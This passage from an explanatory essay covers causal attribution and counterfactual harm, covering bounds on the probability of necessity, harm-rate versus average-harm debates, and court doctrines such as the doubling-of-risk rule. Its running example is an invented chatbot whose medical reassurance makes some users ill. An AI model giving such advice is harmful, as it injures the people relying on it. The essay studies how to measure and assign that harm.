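Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper first published in 2000, worked out what data can establish about this probability. They show that if there is no confounding, meaning that exposed and unexposed people would respond alike on average, it must lie between two limits:

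1 − 1/RR ≤ probability of necessity ≤ (1 − R₀)/R₁

The lower limit cannot go below 0, and the upper limit cannot exceed 1. Both limits come from counting people. Without the chatbot, 2,000 users would have fallen ill, so at most 2,000 of the 2,600 ill users would have been ill anyway. The chatbot therefore made at least 600 of them ill, or 23%. For the upper limit, 9,998,000 users would have stayed well without the chatbot, and all 2,600 ill users could have been among them. The formula gives 0.9998/0.00026, or about 3,800, so the upper limit is capped at 100%.

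The upper limit is 100% for any rare outcome, because enough people would have stayed well without the exposure to account for every case. It falls below 100% only when the outcome is common. Suppose an exposure raised a risk from 60% to 78%, which is also an RR of 1.3. Only 40% of people would have stayed well without the exposure, so it can have caused at most 40 of every 78 cases. The range would then be 23% to 51%.

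Tian and Pearl proved that nobody can narrow these limits without further data or assumptions. If the exposure never prevents the illness, the probability of necessity equals the lower limit and therefore the attributable fraction. The lower limit passes 50% when the RR exceeds 2, a threshold that courts have often used. But the fraction validly measures the probability of necessity only if there is no confounding and the exposure never prevents the illness. Tian and Pearl complain that writers on attribution rarely state these assumptions.

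Confounding can make the fraction too low as well as too high. Tian and Pearl illustrate this with an invented lawsuit over Mr A, who chose to take a painkiller and died. In a randomised trial, 16 per 1,000 people who took the drug died, compared with 14 per 1,000 who did not take it. The trial gives an attributable fraction of 2/16, or 12.5%. In a separate study, people chose whether to take the drug, and half did. Of those who took it, 2 per 1,000 died, compared with 28 per 1,000 of those who did not.

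Combining the two studies shows that the drug killed Mr A, even though it looks protective in the second study. According to the trial, 14 in every 1,000 people would die without the drug. In the second study, people who avoided the drug and died make up 14 in every 1,000 of the whole population. They account for everyone who would have died without the drug, so nobody who chose to take it would have died without it. The probability of necessity for Mr A is therefore 100%, eight times the figure from the trial alone. Tian and Pearl say they contrived the numbers, but something similar could happen with a chatbot. If the people most likely to fall ill go straight to a doctor, few of those who rely on the chatbot would have fallen ill anyway, and a trial that assigned it at random would understate the probability that it caused their illnesses. If investigators cannot rule out confounding and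 have only one kind of study, the probability of necessity could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

### If the illness is partly a matter of chance

*Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) shows that the same limits apply even if users' outcomes still depend on chance after every cause is fixed, as long as no one adds further assumptions.

Watson and Beckers also consider the case where there are no hidden causes, so that users differ only in their luck. The probability of necessity is then 1 − R₀, the chance that the person would stay well if their luck were redrawn without the exposure. For the chatbot, this comes to 99.98%. This figure does not depend on the RR, so a chatbot that caused one extra case among ten million users would get the same 99.98%. The formula is correct for Watson and Beckers's definition, but it mostly reflects how rare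 the illness is, and a court could not use it to distinguish a dangerous chatbot from a nearly harmless one. Users also differ in their health and habits in ways that no study fully records. When these hidden differences affect both who uses the chatbot and who falls ill, Watson and Beckers generally cannot give a single figure.

### Narrowing the range with more evidence

The range of 23% to 100% applies to a user if we know nothing else about them. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) derives narrower limits by using other information about the people in a study. Suppose the chatbot's logs show that two million users asked about the early symptom and the other eight million did not. Suppose also that both groups have the same baseline risk, and that all 600 excess cases are among those who asked.

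| Group | Expected cases | Observed cases | RR | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about the symptom | 400 | 1,000 | 2.5 | 60% |
| Did not ask | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1 | 0% |

A user who asked now has at least a 60% chance of being one of the chatbot's victims. The upper limit moves only with some knowledge of how the harm happens. If investigators are sure that the chatbot could not have affected anyone who did not ask, it caused at most 1,000 of the 2,600 cases. That lowers the upper limit for a randomly chosen ill user from 100% to 38%. (People who notice a symptom would probably have a higher baseline risk than everyone else, which would make the real RR in this group lower than 2.5.)

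*Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) extends this approach to cases where investigators know only part of the causal structure, and finds that this knowledge can still tighten the limits.

A detailed record of one person's case can also narrow the bounds on the probability that the model caused it. *Sharp bounds for posterior causal attribution given complete factual records* (Zhou and Sun, 2026) analyses a chain of events in which a cause acts only through an intermediate step. In a chatbot version of its numerical example, reassurance raises the chance of putting off treatment from 30% to 60%, and putting it off raises the chance of illness from 20% to 80%. The overall risk of illness is then 56% with the reassurance and 38% without it, so the probability that a reassured person who fell ill would have stayed well without the reassurance is at least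 32%. If the claimant's records show that she did put off treatment, the minimum rises to 37.5%, though the maximum remains 100%. The calculation requires the unmeasured influences on one step to be independent of those on the other.

In a larger example from the same paper, the limits for one person start at 20% and 100%. Assumptions that rule out prevention at each stage reduce the upper limit to 45% but leave the lower limit at 20%. For a chatbot, medical records and chat logs could supply the detailed history, but they could not show that the chatbot never helps people like the claimant.

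### The dispute over using the fraction anyway

*Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose* (Greenland, 1999) describes equating the attributable fraction with the probability of causation, without qualification, as one of the most common errors expert witnesses make. According to the paper, the error had by then entered judicial precedents and legislation. Greenland and Robins had already criticised a 1980s American bill that would have given full compensation only where the probability of causation exceeded 50%. They pointed out that estimating this probability from the excess fraction would be biased against claimants.

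In *Epidemiological evidence in proof of specific causation* (2011), the philosopher Alex Broadbent largely agrees. He argues that a high RR can be enough to prove causation in one person's case when there is no other evidence, but that a low RR does not disprove it. Courts should therefore treat the attributable fraction as a minimum.

In Schachtman Law's *Broadbent on the Relative Risk > 2 Argument*, a lawyer replies that Greenland and Broadbent have only raised possibilities. In the lawyer's view, if the RR is the only evidence, a court has no reason to suppose that the exposure hastened or prevented any cases, and should treat the fraction as the probability that the exposure caused the claimant's illness. A claimant who thinks the exposure hastened her illness should produce evidence that it did. The lawyer adds that epidemiologists can look for this by comparing risks over shorter periods,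 and lists several scientists who have endorsed the doubling threshold.

This is a reasonable argument about who should bear the burden of proof, but a weaker one about probability. Setting the probability at 23% assumes that the chatbot hastened no illnesses and prevented none. Someone who knew only the RR would have no grounds for being certain of that, and giving any weight to the alternatives raises the estimate above 23%. Shorter study periods can show that an exposure brought some cases forward, which raises the minimum, but not how many of the remaining cases it hastened. The lawyer's point that the RR itself must be sound is stronger. If a hidden difference between users and non-users accounts for part of the RR of 1.3, even 23% could be too high.

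If the RR is the only evidence, whether the court treats 23% as an estimate or a minimum may not affect the verdict. The claimant has to show a probability above 50%, and neither "about 23%" nor "at least 23%" is enough. The choice matters when she has other evidence, such as a chat log showing that she cancelled an appointment after reading the advice. A court that took 23% as its estimate would start with the odds more than three to one against her. If it took 23% as a minimum, the population figures would not count against her, and the decision would depend on the log and the medical evidence.

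## Harm to some people versus harm on average

A chatbot that causes some illnesses and prevents others is a problem for regulators as well as courts. Suppose a second chatbot also has ten million users. In a year, it makes 500 people ill who would otherwise have stayed well and prevents illness in 500 others, so the total is 2,000 cases with or without it. Whether this chatbot is harmful depends on whether harm means making some people ill or raising the total number of cases.

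Under the counterfactual definition, an AI system harms anyone who ends up worse off than the same person would have been under the comparator. The harm rate is the share of people in that position:

harm rate = P(Y₁ = 1 and Y₀ = 0)

The second chatbot has a harm rate of 500 in ten million, or 5 per 100,000, so it is harmful.

Average harm is a fall in expected utility, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is:

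average harm: expected utility with the AI < expected utility without it

If illness is the only outcome that matters, the second chatbot does no average harm, because its users' risk is 20 per 100,000 with or without the chatbot. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, call average harm "interventionist harm" because experiments can measure it. They compare people who share the same known features, so a system can do average harm to one group of users and not to another.

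The risk difference is the harm rate minus the rate of prevented illness, which for the second chatbot is 5 − 5 = 0.

### What a randomised trial can show

If researchers assigned the original chatbot to people at random and measured both risks exactly, they could calculate every total in this table for ten million users, but not x, the number of people who would fall ill either way.

| | Ill without it | Well without it | Total |
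|---|---|---|---|
| Ill with it | x | 2,600 − x | 2,600 |
| Well with it | 2,000 − x | 9,995,400 + x | 9,997,400 |
| Total | 2,000 | 9,998,000 | 10,000,000 |

The totals give the risk difference, and so the average harm. The number of people harmed is 2,600 − x, which lies between 600 and 2,600, as with the limits on the probability of necessity. Among ten million users, that is a harm rate of 6 to 26 per 100,000. In general:

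max(0, R₁ − R₀) ≤ harm rate ≤ min(R₁, 1 − R₀)

A larger trial would not reveal x. For the second chatbot, the range is 0 to 20 per 100,000, so a trial could not distinguish it from a chatbot that affects nobody.

*Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022) describes a drug trial with the same problem. In both arms, 10% of patients die. The drug might have no effect on deaths, or it might save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. If it also relieves pain, everyone would want it in the first case, but people with mild pain would have good reason to refuse it in the second.

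The two limits are equal only if everyone in one arm of the trial has the same outcome. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call this "a most unusual state of affairs".

### The case for counting harm to individuals

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%, but half of the patients killed by treatment 2, or 10% of all patients, would have survived untreated. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1, and that no measure based only on survival rates can explain why.

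Their definition measures harm against a default action, such as giving no treatment. The harm is the utility a person loses compared with the default, and counts as zero if she does at least as well. They define benefit in the same way for gains, and prove that:

expected benefit − expected harm = change in expected utility

Someone who maximises expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm in return for an equal amount of extra benefit. To change this, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty of λ times the harm, where a larger λ means greater reluctance to cause harm.

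They tried the penalty on a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to trial data. A dose slightly below the most effective one cut the expected harm by 90% and the average improvement in symptoms by only 2%. However, the 90% figure depends on the model's assumptions about how the same patient would respond to different doses, which the trials could not test.

Richens and colleagues also apply their definition to AI assistants. Alice has invested $80 in the stock market, and her assistant finds a trade that would add $10 to her return whatever the market does. An assistant that penalises variation in her return never chooses this trade and instead shrinks or even cancels her investment, because it treats market losses as if it had caused them. An assistant that penalises only harm never reduces her expected return.

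Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, agree that treatment 1 is less harmful, but calculate that it harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%. They object to comparing each treatment only with no treatment, because doctors could also have chosen the other treatment. Under treatment 1, 20% of patients die, and treatment 2 would have cured 80% of them, or 16% of all patients. The paper also rejects the but-for test as the definition of causation. Its 20% figure equals the share of patients treatment 2 kills, including those the disease would have killed anyway. The harm rate of treatment 1 is therefore 0% or 16%, depending on the comparator and the theory of causation, even though nobody disagrees about the medical facts.

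Beckers and colleagues also warn against simply adding up harm across people. Two policies might each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000, but most people would feel differently about them if one harmed only poor members of a minority and the other harmed people effectively at random.

### Men, women and an invented drug

Mueller and Pearl combine a trial with data on people's own choices, as Tian and Pearl did for Mr A, to reveal harm that the trial alone doesn't show. In their invented example, 49% of both men and women with a deadly disease survive if assigned a drug, and 21% survive without it. Outside the trial, 70% of each sex choose the drug. Among men, 70% of those who choose it survive, as do 70% of those who avoid it.

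Men who choose the drug and survive therefore make up 49% of all men (70% of 70%). The trial shows that only 49% of men would survive if all of them took it, so none of the men who avoid the drug would survive on it. But 70% of the men who avoid it survive. These survivors make up 21% of all men, and the drug would kill them. Similar reasoning shows that it saves 49% of men. Women's survival rates outside the trial differ from men's and imply that the drug saves 28% of women and kills none.

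Mueller and Pearl conclude that women should take the drug without hesitation but that men have cause for concern. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) reply that this comparison is unfair because Mueller and Pearl used the extra data only in the counterfactual analysis. An analyst of average harm can also use the data, by dividing men by whether they would choose the drug. The drug raises survival from 0% to 70% among men who would choose it and cuts survival from 70% to 0% among men who would avoid it. It therefore harms the avoiders on average, and the best policy is to let men choose, since 70% of all men then survive.

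Sarvet and Stensrud prove that this holds in general. If both analysts use the same trial and the same data on people's choices, one analyst can be sure that the harm rate is above zero exactly when the other finds average harm in at least one of the two groups. This undercuts the claim that only counterfactual reasoning can detect such harm. It does not settle how much the harm should count when a doctor cannot tell which group a patient is in.

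### The case against

Dawid and Senn call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided". In their view, a doctor should give a treatment whenever it makes recovery more likely for patients with the same known features. No other rule based on the same information produces more recoveries. Suppose a doctor does not know which choice a man would make about the invented drug, and counts harm three times as heavily as benefit. The weighted harm is three times 21, or 63, which is more than the benefit of 49, so the doctor withholds the drug from men. As a result, 21% of them survive, compared with 49% if they had been given the drug.

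This is a powerful objection to such a heavy weight. A defender can reply that the objection assumes only the number of survivors matters, when the dispute is about whether killing a patient is worse than failing to save one. But the defender then has to justify the extra deaths.

Dawid and Senn also doubt that the harm rate means anything. They think a person has definite outcomes under both treatments only if the universe is fully deterministic, and that even then nobody could know both. Sarvet and Stensrud add that patients would almost never learn whether a treatment had harmed them in this sense, so nobody could check by direct observation whether a policy had succeeded.

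Mueller and Pearl's method also has a practical weakness, because it requires the people in the trial to be like the people making their own choices. Dawid and Senn give the example of TARGET, an arthritis trial with two sub-studies of nearly identical design. The patients in the two sub-studies differed in important ways at the start, and even patients taking the same drug had different results in each. Volunteers in a chatbot trial could easily differ more than this from the chatbot's ordinary users.

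Sarvet and Stensrud argue that medical ethics does not clearly support the counterfactual definition either. A doctor can meet the standard of due care by giving a new treatment that does as well on average as the old one, even though it will probably leave some patients worse off. If due care satisfies "first, do no harm", the harm in that maxim can't simply be counterfactual harm.

### A ranking that goes in a circle

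Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, raise a different problem, which appears when there are more than two options. They invent three ways of treating latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet become active disease. They rank six outcomes from worst to best:

1. death within a year
2. extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis
3. multidrug-resistant tuberculosis
4. latent tuberculosis
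5. cure with side effects
6. cure without side effects

With no treatment, one sixth of patients die and the rest still have latent tuberculosis. With strong antibiotics, half develop the extensively drug-resistant form and half are cured but have side effects. With weak antibiotics, five sixths develop the multidrug-resistant form and one sixth are cured without side effects.

A doctor switches to a new treatment if it makes at least as many patients better off as worse off. Strong antibiotics always beat no treatment for the half they cure. The other half gain only if they would have died untreated, which applies to at most one sixth of all patients. Between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients are therefore better off. The same method gives the other rows:

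| Switch | Better off | Worse off |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment to strong antibiotics | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| Strong to weak antibiotics | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| No treatment to weak antibiotics | 1/6 to 1/3 | 2/3 to 5/6 |

The doctor would switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones. But weak antibiotics leave at least two thirds of patients worse off than no treatment, so the doctor would then return to no treatment. An AI developer could make the same mistake by testing each new model only against the previous one. Each update could leave more users better off than worse off, even though most users would have done better with the original model.

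### Whether weighting by severity breaks the circle

The rule goes wrong because it treats all differences as equal. It counts avoiding death as one improvement and avoiding the side effects of a cure as another. Sawant and Stensrud therefore score the outcomes and compare average scores:

| Scores for the six outcomes, worst to best | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
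| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 0, 3, 4, 5, 9, 10 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 0, 1, 5, 8, 9, 10 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 5.8 |

Each row gives a consistent ranking because each treatment has a single number. But the last two rows rank the treatments in opposite orders, and Sawant and Stensrud report that choosing suitable scores can produce any order. Severity weights remove the circular ranking, but someone has to decide how much worse one outcome is than another.

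Comparing averages also means giving up the counterfactual definition of harm, because by Richens and colleagues' equation, expected benefit minus expected harm equals the change in average utility. A doctor could keep part of that definition by requiring each switch's expected gains to be at least, say, twice its expected losses. This rule also prevents a circle of improvements, because every switch that causes any loss must raise average utility. Giving extra weight to each harmed patient, regardless of how severe the harm is, is not enough. With a weight of 1.5, the doctor could still approve both steps towards weak antibiotics and reject the direct switch.

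Using the same comparator throughout also prevents circular rankings. If the doctor measures every treatment against no treatment, each has one harm rate, and the treatments can be ranked by that rate. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) gives a more general defence. It shows that preferences about harm satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, including transitivity, if they cover each patient's outcomes under all the options at once. Circles can arise when the value of an option depends on which other option is available.

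Koch and colleagues also answer an objection by Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil, who imagined a choice between two games of Russian roulette, with a 1/6 and a 1/7 chance of death. If the two results are independent, choosing the safer game saves 14% of players and kills 12% who would have survived the other. Someone who gave half weight to the lives saved would choose the more dangerous game, which is absurd. Koch and colleagues apply the same numbers to a judge deciding whether to require cash bail. In their example, bail prevents the rearrest of 14% of defendants and causes the rearrest of another 12%. A judge might reasonably give more weight to the harm the state causes. The example shows that unequal weights can be coherent, but not that they are right for medical advice, where the same person usually stands to gain or lose.

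### Capping the harm rate

Researchers have recently tried to limit the harm rate while still improving average outcomes. Sarvet and Stensrud had already pointed out that, if the outcome is death, a policy chosen to minimise deaths within a limit on the harm rate will in general result in more deaths than one chosen only to minimise deaths.

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning, which trains a program to choose actions that earn the highest total reward over time. In a small example, four patients each receive surgery or medication at two points in time. Surgery both times gives the best total outcome, 30, but half of the operations leave the patient worse off than medication would have. Using surgery only the first time lowers the total to 29 and the harm rate to a quarter.

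Li and colleagues subtract a penalty for harm from the program's reward, and show that a suitable penalty is equivalent to a cap. On records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, one such penalty reduced the estimated harm rate from 27% to 12% and the outcome score from 6.06 to 5.32. They could not learn from the data how strongly a patient's outcomes under two treatments are correlated, so they had to assume a correlation to estimate the harm rate. With this penalty, the estimated rate was between 12% and 13% for assumed correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1. A negative correlation, where patients who do well on one treatment tend to do badly on the other, would make harm more common.

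*Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (Scauda, Freidling and Zhao, 2026) can avoid this assumption by capping the highest harm rate consistent with the data. The method scores each group by dividing its average gain from switching treatment by its worst-case harm, then switches the highest-scoring groups first until it reaches the cap. In one example, a better treatment would raise the success rate from 15% to 65% in one group and from 55% to 95% in another. Switching harms patients who would have succeeded only on the old treatment. In the first group, that could be up to 15% of patients, so the score is 50/15, or 3.3. In the second, the new treatment fails only 5% of patients, so switching could harm at most 5% and the score is 40/5, or 8. The second group switches first, although its average gain is smaller.

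They also reanalysed data on 987 patients from I-SPY2, a breast cancer trial. One combination of treatment and cancer subtype had top priority for replacement when they ranked by average gain, and three did when they ranked by worst-case harm. The rankings were very uncertain. In simulations with the trial's sample sizes, the method found only about half of the combinations that truly belonged in the top three or the top six. Scauda and colleagues note that their cap applies to the population as a whole and does not protect every person or subgroup.

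A cap on the worst-case harm rate works badly for rare illnesses. Suppose a chatbot lowers its users' risk of an illness from 20 to 15 per 100,000. The data cannot rule out that everyone who fell ill while using it would have stayed well without it, so the worst-case harm rate is 15 per 100,000. A cap of 10 per 100,000 would block this chatbot, even though it reduces the illness by a quarter.

### When an evaluator should use each measure

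Average harm is the better guide for deciding whether to release a model or which of two to release. An evaluator can measure it in a trial, and acting on it reduces total illness. If a model causes 500 illnesses and prevents 900, rejecting it because of the 500 leaves 400 more people ill. The evaluator should weight outcomes by severity, publish the weights, and compare each new model with both a fixed baseline and the previous model.

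The harm rate matters more when the people harmed have a claim of their own. Preventing 500 illnesses does not help the 500 other people whom the second chatbot made ill. The rate also matters more when AI affects people who did not choose to use it, such as emergency patients ranked by software, because they have not accepted a risk in return for a benefit.

A high harm rate can also mean that a model could be much better. If the second chatbot's maker corrected the answers that caused 500 illnesses and kept the ones that prevented 500, its users would have 1,500 cases instead of 2,000. An evaluator who saw only the average effect of zero might conclude that the chatbot was harmless and stop investigating.

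Evaluators can start by measuring average harm separately in different groups. Suppose a trial of the second chatbot found 400 extra cases among users who described an early symptom and 400 fewer among everyone else. The overall effect would still be zero, but the chatbot must have harmed at least 400 people, which raises the lower limit on its harm rate from 0 to 4 per 100,000. Evaluators would also know to examine the conversations in which users described an early symptom.

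## Proof of causation in toxic-exposure cases and in lawsuits over chatbots

An evaluator can establish that a chatbot harmed at least 400 people without identifying any of them, but a court hearing a claim for damages has to decide whether the claimant is one of them. When the evidence comes from studies of groups, American courts usually consider separately whether the exposure can cause this kind of injury (general causation) and whether it caused this claimant's injury (specific causation).

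Judges adopted this division fairly recently. According to the Restatement commentary on Open Casebook, until the early 1980s a qualified expert's opinion that a substance had caused the claimant's disease was sufficient evidence. The lawsuits over Agent Orange and over Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, then led some judges to doubt that juries could choose between conflicting experts. Courts began to examine the studies behind the experts' opinions. These studies dealt with groups, so a claimant also had to connect the results to her own illness.

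The two stages organise a court's reasoning and are not formal requirements. A worker with a broken wrist does not need a group study to prove what caused the injury. If a disease has only one known cause, as asbestosis does, proof that the substance can cause the disease also establishes that it caused the claimant's case.

### Whether the exposure can cause the injury

Evidence for general causation usually begins with an association, meaning a higher rate of disease among exposed people. Experts then consider whether chance, errors in the study or some other difference between the groups could explain it. They often use the Hill guidelines, a list of factors for judging whether an association is causal. The Restatement commentary stresses that no algorithm exists for applying the list and that reasonable scientists can disagree about the result.

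A claim against the invented chatbot passes this stage because the chatbot is stipulated to have caused the excess. Someone suing over a real chatbot may have no study to cite. Most courts do not reject a claim solely for that reason, since epidemiological studies are expensive and slow, and some people have to sue before anyone has done one. One court in the Bendectin litigation did say that claimants always needed statistically significant epidemiological evidence. The commentary calls this the peak of overreliance on scientific thresholds.

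In a few cases, courts have accepted other evidence in place of group studies. The evidence included a good explanation of how the substance could cause the disease, the ruling out of other known causes, a rapid reaction, and symptoms that faded when exposure stopped and returned when it resumed. A chatbot user might have similar evidence if his delusions faded when he stopped using the chatbot and returned when he started again. A family suing over a death cannot show this pattern, nor can a patient whose illness developed slowly after a missed appointment.

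### The doubling-of-risk rule

For specific causation, many courts have converted the relative risk into a probability and compared it with the civil standard of proof. The attributable fraction passes one half when the relative risk passes 2:

(RR − 1)/RR > 1/2

2(RR − 1) > RR

RR > 2

In *Cook v. United States* (1982), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied the rule to the swine flu vaccine. The American government began a mass vaccination programme in October 1976 and stopped it in December, after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that can cause paralysis. Congress had made the government liable in place of the manufacturers. The government accepted liability for everyone who developed the syndrome within ten weeks of vaccination, because its own data showed that vaccinated people developed it at more than twice the rate of unvaccinated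 people until shortly before the ten-week mark. In the third week after vaccination, the rate was nearly 3.5 cases per million people, compared with 0.22 among the unvaccinated, which gives a relative risk of about 16 and an attributable fraction of 94%.

The three claimants in *Cook* fell ill between twelve and a half and thirteen and a half weeks after vaccination. Their expert, an economist named Bear, calculated a weekly rate of 0.79 cases per million among people vaccinated that long before, against a baseline of 0.24, which gave a relative risk of 3.3. The court accepted the doubling rule but not these figures, and the claimants lost. Studies of the baseline had produced rates from 0.19 to 0.44, and the judge saw no sound reason to prefer one of them. Bear's rate was less than double the highest. Bear had also multiplied a few late cases to allow for others that he believed doctors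 had not reported.

Four years later, another judge applied the same rule to a very similar illness and reached the opposite result. Louis Manko entered hospital with paralysis about thirteen weeks after his vaccination. In *Manko v. United States* (1986), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri counted 29 cases that began 11 to 16 weeks after vaccination, where 7.449 were expected, a relative risk of 3.89. Manko had also had a flu-like illness shortly before, which can trigger the syndrome, so his experts multiplied the relative risk by 0.873 to get 3.396. This gives an attributable fraction of 71%. The court awarded $1,171,442.01 and did not reduce the award for the remaining 29%.

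The two results differed because of the data. The judge in *Manko* believed that the government's expert panel had wrongly left out many cases, and he accepted a larger count from one of the experts who had testified in *Cook*. With a disease this rare, the answer depended on a few dozen case reports and a disputed baseline, which made the threshold of 2 less precise than it looks.

*Manko* is also weaker authority for the doubling rule than it seems. The trial judge gave a second reason for his decision, finding from the testimony of Manko's family and colleagues that the first symptoms appeared within three weeks of the vaccination. The government conceded that the vaccine was to blame if symptoms began that early. In *Manko v. U.S.* (1987), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit upheld liability on that finding alone, without relying on the relative risk.

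### A relative risk of 1.3 in court

In *Marder v. G.D. Searle & Co.* (1986), seventeen plaintiffs blamed a copper contraceptive device for injuries that included pelvic inflammatory disease, an infection of the reproductive organs. They relied on evidence with the same relative risk as the invented chatbot. One study put the relative risk at 1.3 for women who had used only a copper device and 1.9 for women who had ever used one. About 2% to 3% of American women develop the disease, so a woman with a 3% baseline risk would have had a risk of 3.9% or 5.7%. The jury could not agree. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland noted that neither figure showed a doubling of risk, and the plaintiffs recovered nothing.

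The evidence was weaker than in the chatbot example, where the RR of 1.3 is exact. The 95% confidence interval around the study's estimate of 1.3, a range that allows for chance, ran from 0.6 to 3.0, so the device might have tripled the risk or reduced it. The plaintiffs pointed to the upper end of the range, and the judge called this speculation.

However, the trial was about whether the device could cause these injuries at all, and the doubling rule does not apply to that question. An exposure that raises a risk by 30% can plainly cause illness, as the 600 excess cases in the example show. Bexis (2007) warns lawyers for manufacturers against applying the rule this way, citing *In re Hanford Nuclear Reservation Litigation*, a case about people exposed to radiation from a nuclear site in Washington State. In that case, a federal appeals court confined the doubling requirement to specific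 causation and overturned the lower court's ruling. The *Marder* judge's reasoning would have been stronger if he had relied only on the uncertainty of the studies and the poor support for the plaintiffs' theories.

### Courts that reject a fixed threshold

American courts disagree about whether a claimant must show a doubling of risk. Tortini's *Matrixx Unloaded* (2011), a lawyer's blog page that favours this requirement, lists decisions on both sides. The Ninth Circuit in 1995 and the Texas Supreme Court in 1997 required epidemiological evidence to show that the risk had more than doubled. But a Texas appeals court wrote in 1998 that toxic-exposure cases have no such requirement, and another court held in 1997 that a doubling was relevant but not legally necessary. The Third Circuit rejected a trial court's use of a "doubling dose" in litigation over the Three Mile Island nuclear accident.

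Some of this disagreement is about what other evidence a claimant has. The judge in the Agent Orange case required at least a doubling of risk "if epidemiological studies alone are relied upon". Under that rule, a claimant with a lower relative risk could still prove causation with the help of medical records.

Sanders (2009) observes in *The Controversial Comment C* that the Restatement's rule placing the burden of proof on the claimant is uncontroversial. The Restatement's comment on toxic substances, which calls a compulsory threshold "usually inappropriate", is controversial. A relative risk above 2, in a sound study of people like the claimant, should allow a jury to find in her favour but not require it to. A lower figure may be enough when other evidence supports her, but even a figure above 2 may not be enough if she had a smaller dose than the people in the study or more exposure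 to the disease's other causes.

The rule can also understate the probability of causation, because the attributable fraction omits cases that the exposure only hastened and subtracts cases that it prevented. The rule also makes a defendant's total liability jump at the threshold. If the invented chatbot had a relative risk of 1.9, its users would have 3,800 cases, 1,800 of them excess, and under a strict doubling rule no one would recover damages. At 2.1, there would be 4,200 cases, 2,200 of them excess, and the maker would owe full damages to all 4,200 claimants, even though 2,000 cases would have been expected without the chatbot.

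### How evidence about one person moves the estimate

A claimant can raise the probability by ruling out other causes of her illness, a method the Restatement calls differential etiology. Suppose that some of the 2,000 expected cases in the chatbot example have known causes, such as an inherited condition, and that the claimant's medical records rule out all of these causes. Suppose also that these causes act independently of the chatbot, and that the chatbot neither hastened nor prevented any cases.

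| Share of expected cases ruled out | Expected cases left | Excess cases | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 600 | 23% |
| 50% | 1,000 | 600 | 38% |
| 70% | 600 | 600 | 50% |
| 90% | 200 | 600 | 75% |

For a relative risk (RR) between 1 and 2, the claimant has to rule out causes that account for more than 2 − RR of the expected cases. This threshold is 70% at an RR of 1.3 and 20% at an RR of 1.8. The New Jersey Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Landrigan v. Celotex* (1992), in which a widow blamed asbestos for her husband's colon cancer. The relative risk was about 1.55, but her expert had also considered the husband's exposure and lack of other risk factors, and the court sent the case back for the trial judge to reconsider. The method does little to help a claimant whose disease has mostly unknown causes, since she can't rule those out.

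Individual evidence can also lower the estimate, as Manko's flu-like illness did.

A chat log differs because it may contain direct evidence of how the user reacted. If the court starts from 23%, the odds that the chatbot caused the illness are 600 to 2,000, or 0.3. The log raises the probability above 50% if such a log is more than 3.3 times as likely to exist in cases the chatbot caused as in other cases. A log in which the user cancels her appointment after reading that her symptom is harmless might easily meet this test, but one in which she says nothing after reading the same answer might not. Nobody has measured these ratios, so a judge or jury would have to estimate them.

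### Material contribution and the asbestos exception

English law also starts from the but-for test but has relaxed it in two ways. The older relaxation allows liability when the defendant's fault materially contributed to the damage itself. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a steelworker developed a lung disease after breathing silica dust from two sources, only one of which was his employer's fault. The disease came from the accumulated dust, and the House of Lords held the employer liable because the wrongful part had contributed to it more than trivially.

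The House of Lords went further in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002). Several employers had negligently exposed workers to asbestos, and the workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. Scientists could not determine which employer's fibres had started the cancer, but the Lords allowed the claims because each employer had materially increased the risk.

The UK Supreme Court extended this to a single negligent employer in *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011). Enid Costello, an office worker, had breathed small amounts of asbestos at her employer's factory and in the general air. The trial judge put her risk of mesothelioma at 24 per million from the general air and 28.39 per million with the factory's contribution, an increase of 18%. The employer argued that the claim required a doubling of the risk. The Supreme Court disagreed, and Costello's daughter won even though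 the attributable fraction was only about 15%. Under a 2006 statute, an employer liable for mesothelioma must pay for the whole injury.

The hypothetical chatbot raises its users' risk by 30%, which is more than the factory raised Costello's. But English courts have kept the exception narrow. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), a premature baby received too much oxygen and lost most of his sight. Excess oxygen was one of five possible causes, and the House of Lords refused to infer that it was the cause merely because it had added to the risk. If a user's illness might have come from bad advice, a long wait at the clinic or a fast-growing disease, the case is more like *Wilsher* than Costello's, where the competing exposures were all to asbestos.

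### The UK statement on harm from AI

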